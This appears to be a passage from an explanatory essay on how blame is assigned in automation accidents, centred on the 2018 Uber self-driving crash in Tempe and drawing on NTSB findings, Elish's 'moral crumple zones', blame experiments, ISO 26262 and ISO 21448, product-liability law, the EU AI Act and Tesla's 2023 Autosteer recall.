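On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own self-driving software. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

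The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been. It then treated her as either stationary or travelling along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. The software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only by tracking their movement while it continued to classify them as a pedestrian.

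The software detected that Herzberg was in the car's path 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. It gave Vasquez no warning during that second. After that, it could brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph.

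The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and the NTSB found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car. The software delayed braking because Uber had designed it to. It's less clear whether software that classifies a woman as a vehicle meets its specification, since nobody can write a complete specification for recognising pedestrians.

Uber's limits on braking also mattered. The software could slow the car by at most 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it took 1.4 seconds to reach that limit. The table shows the car's estimated speed on reaching Herzberg if it had begun braking 1.2 seconds earlier, based on its recorded speeds.

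| Braking | Speed on reaching Herzberg |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 39 mph |
| Within both of Uber's limits | About 35 mph |
| At Uber's maximum force from the start | About 17 mph |
| As hard as the road surface allowed from the start | Almost stopped |

The last two estimates are optimistic because real brakes take a moment to reach full force. Removing only the one-second delay, the most striking part of the design, would have reduced the speed by only about 4 mph. More time was lost in the 4.4 seconds when the car had detected Herzberg but the software did not predict that she would cross its path.

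The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic braking. Volvo's simulations suggest these features might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. In a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it. Uber had switched both features off during tests because their radar might interfere with its own. This avoided a possible dysfunctional interaction between two working systems but removed a layer of protection. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and left Volvo's features on.

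### Investigators and prosecutors

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards where she had put it. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

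The investigators also criticized Uber. About five months before the crash, the company had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointing at the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. It had no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally met people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber trained operators for this, so it knew about the danger, which its software was poorly equipped to anticipate.

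The NTSB also examined the regulators. Arizona let companies test self-driving cars on public roads without applying for permission, as long as someone was in the car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, invited developers to submit safety reports but did not require them or approve the ones it received. The NTSB listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor, along with Uber's poor safety culture and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. It recommended that NHTSA make the reports compulsory and evaluate them, and that Arizona have experts review each company's application before allowing tests.

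The investigation therefore covered the organisation and the oversight agencies that Chiou fears people will overlook. But its official purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and federal law bars people from using its reports in lawsuits for damages. Many people probably miss this distinction when they read that an operator's conduct was the "probable cause" of a death.

The criminal case was much narrower. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had worked with Uber before, so they asked another county's attorney, Sheila Polk, to decide whether to bring charges. In her letter returning the case, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons. She recommended an expert analysis of the video to establish what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". The letter was dated more than eight months before the NTSB adopted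 its final report.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee, which made a crash only a matter of time. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez's only job was to keep her eyes on the road.

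They also disagreed about what Vasquez had been looking at. Her lawyers said that she was reading a messaging program on her work phone while a television programme played on her own phone. She had told federal investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no sign of this. The NTSB concluded from phone and streaming records that she had been streaming video for the whole trip.

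The outcome fits Chiou's worry, but that doesn't show that the choice of label caused it. Polk's letter uses neither "automation failure" nor "human performance challenges". A simpler explanation is that a criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant committed a particular offence. Guilt is easier to establish for a driver looking at a phone than for a company in which different people decided on the braking, staffing and supervision.

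### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with the Tempe crash. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest operator bears the moral and legal responsibility when a whole automated system malfunctions, despite having limited control over it. This protects the technology's reputation rather than the operator.

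The crash of Air France flight 447 into the Atlantic in 2009 is one of her main examples. Ice crystals blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, and the automation handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. The crew did not recover from the stall, and all 228 people aboard died.

The accident began with blocked sensors, but other equipment made matters worse while working as designed. When the nose was extremely high, the computer rejected the angle-of-attack reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right thing to do, but whenever a pilot did so, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The controls also didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing, and at one point the pilots were pushing in opposite directions.

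Elish argues that American news coverage concentrated on the pilots, and that certification encourages people to blame the pilots in such accidents. An autopilot meets its certification standards if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, but no certificate covers how well the two work together. When the autopilot has passed its test and nobody has tested the interaction, people see the pilot as the only part that can have failed.

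This adds a moral reason for caution when a manufacturer claims its automation worked as designed. Even if the claim is true, people may infer that the operator must have been at fault.

Elish's counterexample, the Therac-25, supports the point. This computerised radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. It could deliver a dose while indicating that it had not, so the technician would deliver more. The patients' pain was the technicians' only sign that anything was wrong. Blame fell mainly on the manufacturer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the problem to the software.

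A recognisable defect therefore helped protect the technicians from blame. Operators of systems without a broken part have no such protection and must argue that the design, the training or the job itself was unreasonable, which is harder to prove and easier to dismiss as an excuse.

Elish says that the systems at Three Mile Island performed as designed, although a relief valve had jammed open. Writing before the final report on the Tempe crash, she also described the misclassification and the disabled automatic braking as "software failures", but disabling the braking was a deliberate choice.

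Vasquez is only a partial example of a moral crumple zone. She had considerable control in the last few seconds, because she could have braked if she had been watching. But Uber had given her a job that people are badly suited to. The NTSB describes humans as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and notes that they become less attentive as the automation becomes more reliable. She deserved some blame, but a fairer process would probably have examined more closely whether people at Uber deserved some too. Uber did face other consequences. For example, Arizona's governor ordered it to suspend its tests in the state eight days after the crash.

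### Experiments on blame

Experiments can show how people usually assign blame, which news coverage of a few famous accidents cannot do. Their results depend on who or what is driving.

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) reports how participants assigned blame for crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. When one wrongly overrode the other, participants blamed whichever had made the mistake. When both should have acted and neither did, participants blamed the machine less than the person. They also blamed the car industry less when control was shared, whether the machine was the main driver or the backup. The Tempe crash was a shared failure to act, so these results support Elish's concern.

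*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* found that people blame these drivers for crashes they could not reasonably avoid. Participants separately rated the responsibility of a driver, her automated car and its manufacturer from 0 to 100, so they could hold all three fully responsible. Blaming the driver therefore doesn't have to reduce the manufacturer's responsibility, although a court that charges only one of them may give that impression.

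By contrast, two studies in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however difficult the situation. Shared control may explain the difference, because Franklin and colleagues compared an automated vehicle with a person driving a car, so there was no backup driver to blame. A research review in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) also reports that people hold humans less responsible as automation increases, partly because they think humans have less control. Moral crumple zones may therefore be a bigger problem for partly automated cars than for fully automated ones.

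Chiou's claim is about wording, so testing it requires a different kind of experiment. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) examines sentences that describe an AI as the one acting, such as Google's statement that its Gemini model can "understand, explain and generate" code. This wording led people with little experience of AI to hold the AI more responsible for a bad outcome.

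But the result does not seem to hold everywhere. *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents* used a scenario in which an adviser on a healthcare platform gave wrong medical advice that cost someone money. Whether the AI adviser was described in human or mechanical terms had no significant effect on how participants assigned responsibility. It mattered more whether the adviser was an AI or a person.

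Evidence about how the name for a whole event affects judgment comes from outside technology. *Blame framing and prior knowledge influence moral judgments* examined the 1921 attack by white mobs on a Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, and found that calling it a "riot", a "massacre" or an "event" can influence how people judge those involved. It also cites an earlier finding that people attribute an event more to an organisation when a news story describes the organisation's actions in the active voice. "Automation failure" is much milder than "massacre", which is a strong moral accusation, so its effect could be far smaller.

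None of these experiments tests Chiou's claim directly, because none describes the same accident as an "automation failure" to some people and a "human performance challenge" to others. Researchers could easily do this by giving accident investigators identical facts under different headings and asking which records they would request first. If the heading changed how many asked for the company's staffing decisions or the regulator's files, Chiou's worry would be justified. Researchers should test both professionals and the public, since training may make professionals less sensitive to the heading.

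### Two standards for road vehicles

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes separate car standards for parts that malfunction and for functions that are inadequate even when nothing malfunctions.

- ISO 26262 covers *functional safety*, the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. A system malfunctions if it fails or behaves in a way its designers did not intend.
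- ISO 21448 covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. These can be gaps in a specification or limits on how well a part performs.

Suppose a car brakes hard on an empty motorway. The hazard falls under ISO 26262 if a short circuit in the radar produced a false signal, but under ISO 21448 if the radar worked properly and the software could not distinguish a metal bridge from a stopped lorry. Engineers might deal with the short circuit by adding a check that detects faulty signals, but for the bridge they would have to improve the software, add another kind of sensor or restrict where the function operates.

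Most of what went wrong with Uber's software would fall under ISO 21448, published in 2022, four years after the crash. The standard covers gaps in the specification, such as discarding Herzberg's earlier positions, and limits on performance, such as failing to recognise her as a pedestrian. It also covers foreseeable misuse, which could include an operator looking at a phone.

Under ISO 21448, engineers must also reduce the risk in known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones. Uber trained its operators for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so the company knew of that hazard. It would be wrong to excuse the software by saying that nobody could have foreseen what Herzberg did.

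The two standards give engineers terms for the distinction that "automation failure" blurs, but some cases are still hard to classify. If Uber's radar had drowned out Volvo's, Volvo's automatic braking might have malfunctioned although neither radar was broken. Engineers could call this either a malfunction of the braking or a gap in the specification for using both radars together. A company that applied both standards would have to deal with the problem under either name, but a company that applied only ISO 26262 might conclude that there was no fault.

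A standard about malfunctions can also address organisations. ISO 26262 requires companies to maintain a safety culture, which Chiou fears a focus on technology will miss. A standard's requirements probably matter more than whether its title mentions failure.

### What people are entitled to expect

The two standards guide engineers, but an injured person who wants compensation usually has to show that a product was *defective*, which does not always mean that something in it broke. Under the European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The 1985 directive it replaces used much the same expectation test.

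This resembles the system-level expectation found throughout the debate about failure, but the word "entitled" makes it stricter. People may expect a car never to crash, but they are not entitled to that much safety. Showing that every part met the manufacturer's own specification does not settle the matter either, because that specification may allow less safety than people are entitled to.

Suppose a company sells a safety system that combines the gas detector that replies within 5 seconds with the controller that ignores readings more than 3 seconds old. A reading takes 4 seconds to arrive, the controller ignores it, and a house explodes. People are surely entitled to expect a gas safety system to shut off the gas when it detects a leak, so the system would be defective even though both devices worked as specified.

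American law varies from state to state, but courts mainly use two tests for a defective design. Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a design is defective if it makes the product more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The gas system would be defective under this test for the same reason as under the European directive. Under the *risk-utility test*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger enough to justify the alternative's cost and disadvantages.

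For example, suppose a detector that responds within 3 seconds costs $5 more, so fitting it to 100,000 systems would cost $500,000. If it were expected to prevent three explosions that would each cause $1 million of harm, the benefit would be $3 million, six times the cost. Courts seldom have such precise figures, but the comparison shows how a design can be defective even if it works as intended.

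The tests are more likely to give different results for complicated automation. Most people know what a gas alarm should do, but few know how often a car should brake for a shadow to avoid overlooking a pedestrian. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited the consumer-expectation test to cases in which people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. In other cases, jurors have to weigh risks and benefits, usually with the help of experts.

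The risk-utility test would suit much of the evidence from Tempe. Uber could have left Volvo's automatic braking on, and after the crash it found a way to do so by changing a radar frequency, which is strong evidence that a safer alternative was practical. But product law fits the case awkwardly, because Uber was testing the car and had not sold it.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential American summary of the law, has a different rule for component suppliers. A supplier is liable if its component was itself defective. If the component was sound, its supplier is liable only if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. The detector's manufacturer would therefore normally not be liable for the explosion if it had only sold detectors that met their specification, but it might be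 if its engineers had helped connect the detector to the controller.

This rule places most of the responsibility on the company that combined the parts, which seems right, since it was best placed to compare their specifications. It also gives suppliers a reason to stay out of integration, even when they know things the integrator needs. For example, a detector manufacturer worried about lawsuits may send a data sheet rather than have an engineer help.

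The EU's AI Act deals with reporting harm rather than compensating people for it. It defines a *serious incident* as an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

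The definition covers an "incident" as well as malfunctioning, which makes it harder for a company to argue that it need not report a death because its system behaved as designed. The word "indirectly" could also cover an AI monitor whose false alarms led a nurse to ignore a real one. But the definition applies only if harm has occurred, so it would miss a dangerous interaction that hurt nobody by luck. The hospital would need its own way of recording near misses.

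### A recall without a broken part

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because of Autosteer, a feature of its Autopilot system that keeps a car in its lane. The driver has to pay attention and be ready to take over. According to the recall notice, Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. The notice did not describe a broken steering motor or a failed camera. Tesla updated the software to make alerts more prominent and add checks on whether drivers were paying attention.

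American law allows for this because a recall requires a safety-related defect, which can be in a vehicle's performance as well as in a component or material. Regulators therefore don't have to find a broken part before requiring a fix. The recall treated drivers' inattention as something the car's design should help prevent, although Tesla had long told drivers that they were responsible. Elish quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, warning in 2015 that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. Tesla had also proposed that drivers approve each automatic lane change with the turn signal, which Elish saw as leaving the driver responsible for an action the car would carry out.

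The idea of designing for inattentive drivers predates 2023. In May 2016, a Tesla driver died in Florida when his car, with Autopilot on, hit a semitrailer. After investigating, the NTSB recommended in 2017 that six manufacturers find better ways to sense whether drivers are engaged and to alert them when they aren't. It later reached similar conclusions about driver inattention and overreliance on automation in a January 2018 crash in Culver City, California.

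Criminal courts continued to deal with individual drivers. In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and hit another car, killing two people. LAist reports that prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022, in what was believed to be the first felony case against someone using a partially automated driving system. The charge is compatible with the later recall, because a driver can be reckless even when the car makes recklessness too easy. A conviction may deter some other drivers, but the recall's update changes every car that receives it.

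Whether the update makes the cars safer depends on how drivers respond to it. More frequent alerts might keep their attention on the road, or drivers might learn to silence the alerts without looking up, much as nurses learn to ignore a monitor's alarms. Engineers could confirm on a test track that every new alert sounds when it should, but they would have to study drivers on ordinary roads to find out whether the alerts keep them attentive.
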